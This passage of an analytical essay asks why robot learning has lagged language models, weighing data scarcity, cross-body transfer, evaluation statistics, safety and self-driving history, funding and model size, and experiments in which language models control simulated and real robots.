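Mismatch could be a rival to data scarcity or one of the reasons for it. A simple formula makes the difference clearer. Let $D_0$ be the data recorded on a given robot and $D_i$ the data from each other body $i$. The amount the robot can effectively use is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_0 + \sum_i w_i D_i$$

where the weight $w_i$ measures how much an hour from body $i$ is worth compared with an hour from the robot itself. Most weights should lie between 0 and 1, but they don't have to. The two humanoids that walked worse after pooling had negative weights for some of the data. *HumanScale* (2026) found that pretraining on human video prepared robots for unfamiliar conditions better than the same amount of robot data did, which implies a weight above 1, presumably because the video was more varied.

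If mismatch is a rival explanation, the weights stay near zero however much data developers collect, and robots would lag even with abundant recordings from other bodies. Successful transfer then weakens that explanation and leaves data scarcity and the other causes to account for more of the lag. If mismatch is instead a reason why usable data is scarce, successful transfer increases the supply. The knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis then predicts that robots will improve at tasks nobody has recorded on them, as the UR5e did with shirts.

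The evidence mostly favors treating the mismatch between bodies as a cause of data scarcity. In Kareer and colleagues' experiment, the weight on human video rose from about zero to a substantial level when pretraining became more varied, even though the robot's body stayed the same. The result also gives some support to Yudkowsky's side, because the pretrained network had become better at learning from others' experience in general. But it needed a large robot dataset to improve in this way.

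Differences between robots can't have caused much of the shortage, though. Even if every robot could have used every other robot's data perfectly in 2025, there was very little to share. How well robots can learn from human data matters far more, because developers now have over a million hours of it. That data is already useful for moving the hand to the right place. It may still be almost useless for controlling the fingers, and more video of the same kind might not change that. A robot hand built more like a human one might make the existing recordings more useful, so for finger work the mismatch is partly a hardware problem.

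## Do slow testing and safety demands hold robots back?

Testing whether a new source of data has helped a robot takes a lot of robot time. Someone has to start the policy, watch what it does, put the objects back and repeat. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, point out that real-world testing takes so many resources that developers can run only a few trials of each policy. Many of the real-robot experiments described so far gave each policy between 20 and 120 trials. That is enough to detect a large improvement, but developers also need to detect small ones.

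### How many trials does a comparison take?

Suppose an old policy succeeds 90% of the time and a new one 95%. The number of trials each policy needs is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates and the two $z$ terms depend on how often the test may mislead. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't real and a 20% risk of missing one that is, which makes the $z$ terms 1.96 and 0.84. The formula then gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 trials. With only 50 trials each, the worse policy would do at least as well as the better one about a fifth of the time.

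The table assumes three minutes per trial, including the time to reset the scene.

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per policy | Robot time per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | about 90 | 4.5 hours |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 | 10 hours |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 | 22 hours |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 | 116 hours |

Testing therefore takes longer as robots get better. Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, which a customer would notice, but confirming the improvement takes almost five days of nonstop trials for each policy.

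Proving that a policy is reliable takes even longer. If a policy's true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 99.9%, a developer needs $0.999^n \le 0.05$, which means 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 150 hours. A policy that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time would almost always fail at least once in such a test, and even one that succeeds 99.99% of the time would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. Strictly speaking, the developer also has to repeat the test after any change to the policy.

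### What careful testing costs

The Toyota Research Institute has run one of the most careful tests of robot policies. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues tested whether pretraining on many tasks makes a new task easier to learn. They pretrained policies on almost 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them on single tasks, and compared them with policies trained on those tasks alone. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. At three minutes each, the simulated trials would have taken one real robot 98 days of nonstop operation.

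The real trials were blind, like GEN-0's. The evaluators ran the policies in random order. Before each trial, they matched the scene to a reference picture laid over the camera image. Then they answered a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the trials and found a 2.3% discrepancy in the recorded successes, nearly half the size of the five-point difference in the example above.

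The fine-tuned pretrained policies needed only a third to a fifth of the task data to match the single-task ones, and their advantage grew in unfamiliar conditions. On one real task, setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them.

But these effects are large. Barreiros and colleagues calculate that 50 trials usually leave a range of uncertainty 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. The warning applies to several of the 20-trial results described earlier.

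After finishing their tests, the researchers also found a bug that had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they estimated the bug's effect with a smaller experiment in simulation. They report that choices about how to scale data often mattered more than changes to the policy's design. A laboratory that can't run enough trials could easily miss the effect of such a choice or attribute it to something else. This would slow progress even if the laboratory had plenty of data.

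### Cheap checking as a rival explanation

Code and mathematics take much less time and labor to check. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, or verify every step of a formal proof, with nobody watching. If a check takes one second, 430 of them take about seven minutes on one computer, and a company can run thousands of computers at once.

An automatic check can also help train the model by supplying the score that reinforcement learning needs for every attempt. A language model can attempt the same problem thousands of times, and training favors whatever worked in the attempts that passed. The model thus generates its own useful experience, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Robots can learn by the same method, but each attempt takes real time and wears out the machine a little, and someone has to judge the result, such as whether a counter is clean.

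Easy checking is therefore a rival explanation for why some fields moved so fast. Lee saw the fastest progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, and in all three a computer can often tell whether an answer works. Law also has plenty of text, but it lacks the quick, accurate feedback that Narayanan thinks helped AI to master chess. For medicine, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that AI may instead be unable to get far beyond existing medical knowledge. That is close to the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, so easy checking and the knowledge bottleneck may each hold in different fields.

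Automatic checking can't explain all of the language models' lead over robots. The models first learned to write by predicting the next word of existing text, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether the text is good. GPT-3 could already write usefully on many subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. Abundant text probably explains most of that early progress, and automatic checking probably explains much of the later speed in code and mathematics. Robots have had little comparable data and little automatic checking, so comparing them with language models can't show which matters more.

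### Can a simulator do the checking?

A simulator tracks where every object is, so a program can check with a simple rule whether an apple is in a bin. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, describes 44 simulated tasks that are scored automatically in this way. The program awards points for each completed step, so a policy gets some credit for a task it almost finishes.

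Simulated scores are useful only if they predict real ones. To check whether they do, the company built simulated copies of eight tasks from a real-robot benchmark and tuned the simulated arms until they followed commands to within millimeters of the real ones. It then tested one policy, which had not trained on any simulated data, in simulation and on real robots. Across the eight tasks, simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.84 for progress and 0.74 for complete success, where 1 would mean that the results lie on a straight line. On the five easier tasks, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.96.

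The simulator did badly on tasks that need precision. The real robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of trials, and the simulated one never did. When the first attempt failed in simulation, the legs of the glasses could fold up, and the policy couldn't recover. The real and simulated robots could behave differently even when their scores were similar. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in every real trial and in 80% of simulated ones, but the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one usually needed many tries.

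With only eight tasks, the true correlation for progress could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97. The test also used a single policy, so it shows that the simulator can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but not whether it can distinguish good policies from bad ones, which is what a developer needs. Simulators seem to be least reliable for evaluating policies on the precise, contact-heavy tasks that they are also worst at training robots to do.

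Another way to reduce the number of trials is to run a tournament. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, which compares policies and ranks them with Elo ratings, as in chess. The comparisons depend on volunteers, though, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to judge policies but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations.

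### Why videos are weak evidence

Because proper tests take so long, outsiders mostly judge robots by videos. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. If each attempt takes three minutes, its developer could film a success in an afternoon. Viewers would learn that the policy can succeed, but almost nothing about how often it does.

The developer can also choose an easy scene. Newman warns that a demonstration may leave out whatever the robot isn't ready for, and Rivière and Denain found signs of this in some videos. In the furniture demonstration, the last plank had specially made handles. In Physical Intelligence's demonstrations with keys, the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks.

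Long, uncut recordings are better evidence than selected clips. If a developer promises to show the next 20 attempts and all of them succeed, the policy's success rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the developer commits beforehand, because one who films all day can probably find 20 successes in a row. Public contests also make it harder to hide failures. Newman saw some impressive feats in videos of the World Humanoid Robot Games, but also many spectacular failures. Selective videos probably make robots' lag look smaller than it is.

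### What a robot can do, and where people allow it

Safety rules can limit where a robot is used without making it less skilled. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse items, works at close to human speed, but Rivière and Denain note that it works in a zone without people. Safety rules hardly explain the failures in the Robot Olympics, where Physical Intelligence's policies failed about half the time in the company's own tests.

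Safety will matter more when many robots share space with people. Suppose a million household robots each do 50 tasks a day and succeed 99.9% of the time. They would fail 50,000 times a day. Most failures would be harmless, such as a dropped sock, but if one in a thousand hurt somebody, there would be 50 injuries a day. A single robot would cause about one injury every 55 years, so a trial in a few dozen homes would probably not reveal the problem.

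Humanoids also don't fit the usual way of making robots safe. A factory can put a fence around an arm and cut the power when someone opens the gate, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. The international standards body ISO published ISO 13482, its standard for personal-care robots, in 2014, long before companies started taking orders for household humanoids. In 2025 an ISO group began work on ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. That standard is for workplaces, so it won't settle what a manufacturer must show before its humanoid can work around small children.

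### The long road for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of how far safety can delay a robot, because they had most of what household robots lack. Their hardware was mature, their controls were simple, and a car's job is mostly to avoid touching things. Developers could record a lot of driving and practice in simulators. They were also well funded. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, raised $16 billion in a single round this year (Waymo, 2026).

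Waymo still took more than 15 years to offer wide service. It began as a Google project in 2009, according to Human Progress, and was testing on public roads soon afterward. It was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026, as Claire Yubin Oh reported for Sherwood News.

FutureSearch found that Waymo was still describing its weekly total as "over half a million" rides in November 2026. But its cars were then driving 6 million miles a week without a driver, about 50% more than in the spring. Sacra puts the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities. In September, Waymo began opening the service to the public in the newest three, Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Much of the service is still in California, where Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are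 Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September, perhaps two-thirds of the total.

The reliability that driving requires explains much of the delay. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the same calculation as for 99.9% reliability, a company would need 250 to 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo took until 2026 to drive that far. Alphabet's chief executive announced in late October that it had passed 300 million miles (Sina Auto, 2026). Less severe crashes are more common, so a company needs fewer miles to show that its cars have fewer of them. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

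Rare events made that reliability hard to reach. Something that happens once in 10 million miles now comes up about every 12 days somewhere in Waymo's fleet. A test fleet driving a million miles a year would have encountered it once every ten years, on average. The cars did lack knowledge in the sense that they had too little experience of unusual situations. But the gap mattered only because a mistake on the road can kill someone. If a car could safely fail once every 10,000 miles, its developers could have ignored most of these events. Missing knowledge and required reliability are therefore not really separate explanations here, since the required reliability determines which gaps matter.

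The 15 years also include delays that had little to do with safety. Google's project started about three years before deep learning sharply improved object recognition. Sensors also mattered, and the first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that cameras alone are not enough.

A loss of public trust can also stop a service suddenly. According to Fortune (2024), General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise started commercial service in San Francisco in 2022, then took its whole fleet off the streets after its handling of an accident in the fall of 2023. Its software presumably drove as well just after the accident as it had before. When Cruise resumed some driving the next year, it put human safety drivers back in the cars.

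Self-driving cars had plenty of data and still took many years to reach the public, so the absence of robots from homes is weak evidence that they lack data. But safety explains little of the present lag in handling objects. Most of the handling tasks Epoch graded had not got beyond the laboratory, whereas cars spent most of their long delay on the road, able to drive but not yet safe enough to drive alone.

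Household robots may also not need to be as reliable as cars, at least at completing chores. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could sell widely at about $20,000. Owners would forgive a robot for leaving one shirt in ten unfolded much more readily than for falling on somebody.

### How restricted deployment keeps data scarce

Safety rules can also hold back robotics by limiting the data robots can collect. If people keep robots out of homes until the robots are safe, the robots can't practice there, which makes it harder for them to become safe in homes.

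Developers of self-driving cars got around this with safety drivers, who could take over within moments. This let an unfinished car collect data on the streets where it would later work. A household robot can have a remote supervisor, but the supervisor can't catch a falling humanoid, and needing one person for each robot removes most of the savings.

Getting through this stage lets a company collect far more data. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 6 million miles a week are about 300,000 hours of driving, 30 times what Generalist was collecting each week in late 2025. Passengers' fares help pay for the driving, although Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. No company has a comparable source of data for housework robots.

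Keeping robots away from people lets companies deploy them sooner, but it limits what the robots can learn. Ambi's sorting machines learned only about packages, and an arm in a zone without people learns nothing about working around small children. To the extent that safety rules cause a shortage of data, the safety explanation is consistent with the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, which predicts that robots would improve quickly if they could practice in thousands of homes. The first test of that prediction may come from small, slow robots that can't seriously hurt anyone.

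## Would more money and larger models have closed the gap?

Putting robots into thousands of homes is expensive, and until recently few investors would fund it. A roboticist quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* complained that "the flywheel of capitalism isn't spinning fast enough yet in robotics."

Venture capital firms put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot startups in the first eleven months of 2026, more than twice the record set in 2025, according to Dealroom data reported in Lichtenberg's *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (2026). But language AI still gets far more money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

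### What the two figures include

The $12 billion is money raised, which startups may spend over several years on motors, factories and wages as well as on training models. Some of it may never arrive. Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Neura, a German robot maker, gets the full sum only if it meets certain milestones. But the $12 billion also leaves out what large companies such as Tesla spend on robots from their own budgets.

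Anthropic's figure is one company's spending over three months, on serving customers as well as research. About half of it, $5.0 billion, seems to have gone on capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Even the research share mostly pays for experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs took up a minority of research compute spending at all three AI companies it studied.

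The best comparison for earlier years comes from *State of Robotics* (2026), by the investment firm F-Prime. The report counts money raised by developers of humanoids or general-purpose robot models in the Americas, Europe and Israel.

| Year | Raised for humanoids and general robot models | Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.3 billion (F-Prime) | $0.43 billion |
| 2026 | nearly $12 billion in eleven months (Dealroom, humanoids only) | nearly $10 billion in one quarter, or close to $40 billion a year |

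So in 2023 one language-model company spent somewhat more on compute than these investors put into all general-purpose robots. By 2026 the ratio was about three to one. The investment figures depend heavily on definitions. For 2025, F-Prime counts $6.1 billion, while State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* gives about $3 billion for humanoids alone.

Robotics as a whole was never that short of money. F-Prime counts $8.5 billion of robotics investment in 2023, and less than 4% of it went to general-purpose robots. Investors were willing to fund self-driving cars, drones and warehouse machines, but had little interest in a robot meant to do everything.

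### How much smaller are robot models?

The leading robot models are also much smaller than language models. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the largest GEN-0 model in Generalist's published comparison has 7 billion. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that frontier language models have trillions.

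Training compute differs even more. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest robot models for handling objects used about 1% as much as frontier models in other fields. That figure compares two trend lines, and many individual models were further behind. π0.5 took about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and xAI's language model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, about 8,000 times as many. Most of a robot model's total usually comes from the vision-language model it is built on. In the ten cases where Epoch could count the robot-specific training separately, the largest amount was about 10²³ operations, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5.

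That much computation is cheap. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, 10²³ operations take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost about $175,000. A run a hundred times larger would cost about $17 million, and a company like Physical Intelligence could afford it even with ten times that amount for experiments. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion this year.

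Epoch also argues that the gap probably reflects how little compute laboratories can use effectively on robots, rather than a lack of access to it, because many of the best handling systems come from laboratories that also train enormous language models. I don't think laboratories' incentive to give scarce chips to products that earn money explains much when the sums are this small, though Epoch left out some models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute.

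A standard approximation helps to explain why developers use so little. Training a network takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens it learns from. Chiam and colleagues say that a robot model takes in a new camera frame a few times a second, and that each frame becomes at most a few hundred tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second, GEN-0's 270,000 hours come to about a trillion tokens. One pass through them with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total. To make good use of much more compute, the developers would need more data or a larger model.

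### Why robot models stay small

A chatbot's user can wait for an answer, but a robot has to react quickly enough to catch a tipping cup. Chiam and colleagues argue that robot developers therefore start with a computer the robot can carry and build a model that fits it, whereas language model developers train the best model they can and then find computers to run it.

A rough formula gives the delay. Processing $T$ tokens with $N$ parameters takes about $2NT$ operations, so a computer that performs $F$ operations a second needs

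$$t \approx \frac{2NT}{F}$$

The table assumes 500 tokens, 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for a data center chip, and a tenth of that for a robot's onboard computer. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which Chiam and colleagues consider the best onboard computer, is roughly a tenth as fast as one of Nvidia's data center chips.

| Parameters | Data center chip | Onboard computer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.005 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
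| 50 billion | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 trillion | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Most models output a short stretch of movement at a time, and the robot carries it out while the model computes the next one. This hides some of the delay, but the robot is then acting on an old picture. With a trillion-parameter model on board, that picture would be ten seconds old.

Real delays are often longer than these. Nvidia's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters, works out its actions by generating video of what will happen next, and it refines that video in several passes. It needs two data center processors to respond about seven times a second. (Some language models use only part of the network for each token, which would make them faster than the table suggests.)

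Putting a data center chip on the robot isn't practical either. The chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, so the chip alone would drain it in about an hour and a half.

Developers can get around much of this by running the model outside the robot, as π0.7 does on a single data center chip. Other designs combine a large model that plans a few times a second with a small one that controls the motors hundreds of times a second, and only the small one has to be on board. Chiam and colleagues found that one newer chip could serve up to seven robots running DreamZero without any of them running out of instructions, but they hadn't checked how well the robots would perform with the shortcuts this required.

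The real-time limit is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to sell a million household robots, but it explains laboratory failures much less well, because researchers can test whether a huge model handles objects better by connecting the robot to a rack of chips and letting it move slowly.

A startup called Nature Will has tried a larger model. Koetsier (2026), in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*, describes its Natura-1, a 50-billion-parameter model that controls robot hands on a 100-millisecond loop. By the table's estimate, a data center chip could run the model at that speed, but a chip on board the robot could not. Natura-1's size alone is not evidence of skill, and in 2023 Google DeepMind had already built RT-2 on a larger vision-language model, with 55 billion parameters.

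### A model can be too small to use its data

Model size matters once there is enough data. Generalist trained GEN-0 models of several sizes and measured how well they predicted the next action on a long task held out of training. The 1-billion-parameter models soon stopped improving, which Generalist calls "ossification", while the 6- and 7-billion-parameter models kept improving as training went on.

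Earlier research on language models had found the same effect in networks with about 10 million parameters. If the comparison is fair, a robot model needs to be about a hundred times larger to avoid the effect. Generalist connects this to Moravec's paradox, because it would mean that physical skill takes more computation than abstract reasoning.

A formula of the kind used for language models shows how a small model can hide the value of data:

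$$L(N,D) = A + \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{a} + \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{b}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of data, and the other symbols are constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $A$ is negligible, the size term is 0.20 and the data term is 0.02. Collecting enough data to halve the data term would then reduce the error only from 0.22 to 0.21. A researcher could easily conclude that data had stopped helping, when in fact the model was too small. A researcher with little data could just as easily enlarge the model, see hardly any gain, and wrongly decide that size was unimportant.

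Robotics may have made both mistakes. RT-2 was large, but in 2023 there was very little robot data for it to learn from. Many other policies were small, and Generalist suggests that small models and small datasets are why nobody had noticed ossification in robots before.

One company found the stall in small models, using one design and measuring prediction error. Some evidence points the other way. Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5 by 60%, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that the smaller version scored 30.8% on one benchmark, against the original's 20.5%. π0.5 evidently had more parameters than it needed, at least for those tasks. Still, a network may need more parameters while it is learning than afterward, and any retraining during the shrinking could explain the higher score.

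A better vision-language model may not help much either. The Substack writer ameliakmichael argues that small models already identify objects and interpret commands well enough, so new frontier models don't usually lead directly to better robot models.

### Money follows progress too

Robotics may have lagged because it had little funding, but slow progress may also have limited its funding. Neura's contract makes this second link explicit by tying funding to milestones. *Physical AI* describes a loop in which better models make robots look more promising, which attracts investment, which pays for better hardware, which collects better data for the next models. A field that starts with poor results will take a long time to start this loop.

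Investors also respond to hopes. State of AI had predicted that humanoid funding would fade because the companies had trouble finding customers. Instead, funding roughly doubled in 2025, and Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion to $39 billion in nineteen months. State of AI attributes this to foundation models (large models trained on broad data), which had made general-purpose robots seem possible. If so, the success of language AI caused much of the robot boom, and the shortage of money before 2023 was partly a reasonable response to not knowing how to build general-purpose robots.

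Money also has to buy something before it can improve a robot. Let $P$ be a robot's performance, $M$ the money spent, $D$ the data, $N$ the model size and $H$ the quality of the hardware. Then

$$\frac{dP}{dM} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial D}\frac{dD}{dM} + \frac{\partial P}{\partial N}\frac{dN}{dM} + \frac{\partial P}{\partial H}\frac{dH}{dM}$$

Only the last two terms compete with the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, because the first is money spent on acquiring knowledge. Much of the new money seems to be going to the first. Lichtenberg quotes an executive at the warehouse-robot company Dexory who says humanoid builders are all setting up "robot gyms" to record movements, with some giving people goggles and gloves to wear.

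A language-sized dataset is no longer absurdly expensive. Goldberg complains that eight hours of this tedious work yield only eight hours of data, so the price is easy to estimate. His 100,000 years come to 876 million hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, the wages would be about $17.5 billion, less than Anthropic spends on compute in six months. If each robot cost $100,000 and worked 20 hours a day for five years, recording everything would take 24,000 robots and bring the total to about $20 billion, before repairs. That money would buy enough hours of data but not necessarily enough variety, which is harder to organize.

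By the same arithmetic, the $0.3 billion raised in 2023 could have paid for 15 million hours of recordings, fifteen times what DYNA-2 used, if the companies had spent it on nothing else. They had good reason not to, because nobody had yet shown that recordings of people would help robots this much, or how large a model had to be to learn from them. More money in 2023 would probably have sped up progress, but companies would have spent much of it on the wrong things.

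### What has the money bought so far?

Money has clearly bought data. GEN-0's training set held 270,000 hours in November 2025, and DYNA-2's held over a million nine months later. Money has also paid for trials in factories and warehouses. F-Prime lists a pilot at BMW in which Figure's robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. In another, Digit moved over 100,000 totes in a warehouse. Each robot did a single repetitive job. *Physical AI* noted in February that humanoids still couldn't handle tasks requiring dexterity and rarely did better than people in warehouses. According to Faisal, F-Prime's Sanjay Aggarwal warned in November that the excitement was ahead of what humanoids can do in production.

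It is too early to call this investment a failure, because most of the money raised since 2023 arrived this year and companies need time to hire people, record data and build robots. But if money for compute and staff had been the main limit, the richest laboratories should have overcome it long ago. Google could have outspent every robot startup in 2023, yet it had not built a general-purpose household robot either.

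If robots improved a great deal when developers spent more on models or hardware without collecting new data, that would be a clearer sign that money had been the limit. If knowledge is the limit, a company with modest funds and excellent recordings should beat a rich one without them, and extra compute should help little until the data grows. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) leans toward the knowledge explanation, but also says progress will depend on how well developers combine the data with simulation and large models.

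Developers could test part of this by training a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one on the same recordings, then having each control the same robot from a data center. At the prices assumed above, training the larger model on one pass through GEN-0's 270,000 hours of data would cost less than $1 million.

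## Can a general language model run a robot without robot training?

Models far larger than any robot policy already exist, and researchers have begun connecting them to robots. A frontier language model can plan, write code and interpret photographs, but it has learned mostly from text and images, with few recordings of movement. A simulated robot costs nothing, can't hurt anyone and resets instantly, so if the model can't do the job in a simulator, robot prices, safety rules and slow trials can't explain the failure.

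This makes it the most direct test yet of the two views. If general learning ability carries over to new domains, a strong language model should control a robot fairly well, and newer models should do better. If knowledge is the bottleneck, the model should interpret the task correctly but carry it out badly. The test is imperfect because the web contains robotics textbooks and code, and AI companies don't fully disclose what else they train their models on.

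### Finding the butter

At first, researchers used language models only as planners. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces this idea to SayCan, a 2022 Google system. Its language model could break a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, but other software had to turn a step like "pick up a rag" into movements.

In 2025 the company Andon Labs tested how well language models could direct a robot that needed almost no motor skill. Its benchmark, Butter-Bench, used a robot vacuum with a camera and a laser sensor. The models chose simple commands such as "go forward" and "rotate" to carry out parts of a butter delivery. The best model scored 40%, while people steering the robot through the same commands averaged 95%. One Claude model, when asked which package probably held the butter, kept turning until it became disoriented.

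Driving a vacuum takes so little motor knowledge that a lack of it can't explain these failures. The models lost track of where they were. Andon Labs expected that developers would probably never ask language models for joint angles and gripper positions, but several groups had done so within a year.

### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

The most detailed of these studies is Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which gave twelve language models control of several simulated bodies. These included the four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, the G1 humanoid with 29, a robot arm fixed to its base, and toy systems such as a balancing pendulum. The study also tested some models on a physical Go2. The models controlled these bodies in four ways, though not every body was controlled in all four.

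| Interface | What the language model does | Where the motor skill comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each motor command, or each small movement of the arm's gripper | The language model itself |
| Programmatic control | Writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program |
| Reinforcement learning | Designs the score and the training of a small new policy | Practice in simulation |
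| Policy control | Steers or corrects a policy that can already move the robot | Earlier robot training |

Under direct control, delay alone would have made the models fail at balancing. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 decisions a second, while a language model that answers without extra reasoning makes one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

A simple model of a falling robot shows how much this matters. Treat the humanoid as a rigid pole with its weight at height $h$. If it starts at rest with a small lean $\theta_0$ and nothing corrects it, the lean grows as

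$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With the weight 70 centimeters up, a lean of 1° reaches about 45° in 1.2 seconds, so the robot would be on the floor before the model's first correction. At 83 decisions a second, the lean would grow by only about 0.1% between corrections.

The researchers therefore paused the simulations of the legged robots and toy systems while each model generated its response. They left the arm's simulation running because an arm bolted to its base doesn't fall over during the delay. Writing a program also avoids the delay, because the finished program runs at full speed without the language model.

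### What failed at the joints

Even with time frozen, no model got the humanoid up from a collapsed position. The four-legged robot was easier. Several models wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. When controlling it directly, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep it balanced but couldn't make it stand up.

The arm had to perform 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. Each model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then chose the gripper's next movement. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of its 200 attempts.

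These failures fit the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, but the models may also have located objects incorrectly. Berman and colleagues tested this possibility by giving the models visual aids.

The most useful aid for the arm was a red cursor that the model could move around the gripper camera's image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. It gave no information about how to move or grip, so poor spatial perception must have caused many of the earlier failures. Depth maps contained similar information for the whole image but made little difference. For the four-legged robot, stating its heading in degrees helped every model tested.

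Mythos Preview still failed about two-thirds of the time with the cursor. Some of those failures may come from missing motor knowledge, but the experiment can't show how many.

The models' failure to train a policy that could stand the humanoid up is weaker evidence. By default, training could use only 32 copies of the simulation at once, and each policy could have at most 200,000 parameters. Digit learned to walk using thousands of copies and a policy seven times that limit. With a similar setup, a language model might be able to produce the missing motor skill itself.

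### Letting a trained policy do the moving

The models did much better when a pretrained policy handled the movement. On the four-legged robot, they only had to set the speed and direction, and a walking policy moved the legs. They could complete simple navigation tasks, but they still failed when they had to remember a layout or plan a long route. On the physical robot, no model completed one loop of an office hallway. Some steered it past openings, and others acted as if it had already turned into a corridor when it hadn't.

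For the arm, the researchers added MolmoAct, a VLA trained on robot data. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did far better this way than on its own, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview interfered too often and spoiled attempts that would have succeeded.

The researchers then created three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Mythos Preview, working with MolmoAct, solved a substantial share of them. So its general abilities helped in unfamiliar situations, even though it had made results worse on familiar tasks. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each model had only 36 trials.

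Newer models generally did better in the study. The combined score, which covers most of the tests, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. On the toy systems, most models' first attempts were about equally poor, but the newer models learned more from their mistakes and did better on later tries. The general-learning view predicts this kind of improvement.

Their learning was mostly short-term, though. Deleting everything between the first ten turns and the last few barely hurt most models' performance on the arm. Practice helped the models plan a route through an easy hallway, but the two tested on a harder course never completed it, even after twenty practice runs.

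### GPT-6 Astra outscores the trained policies

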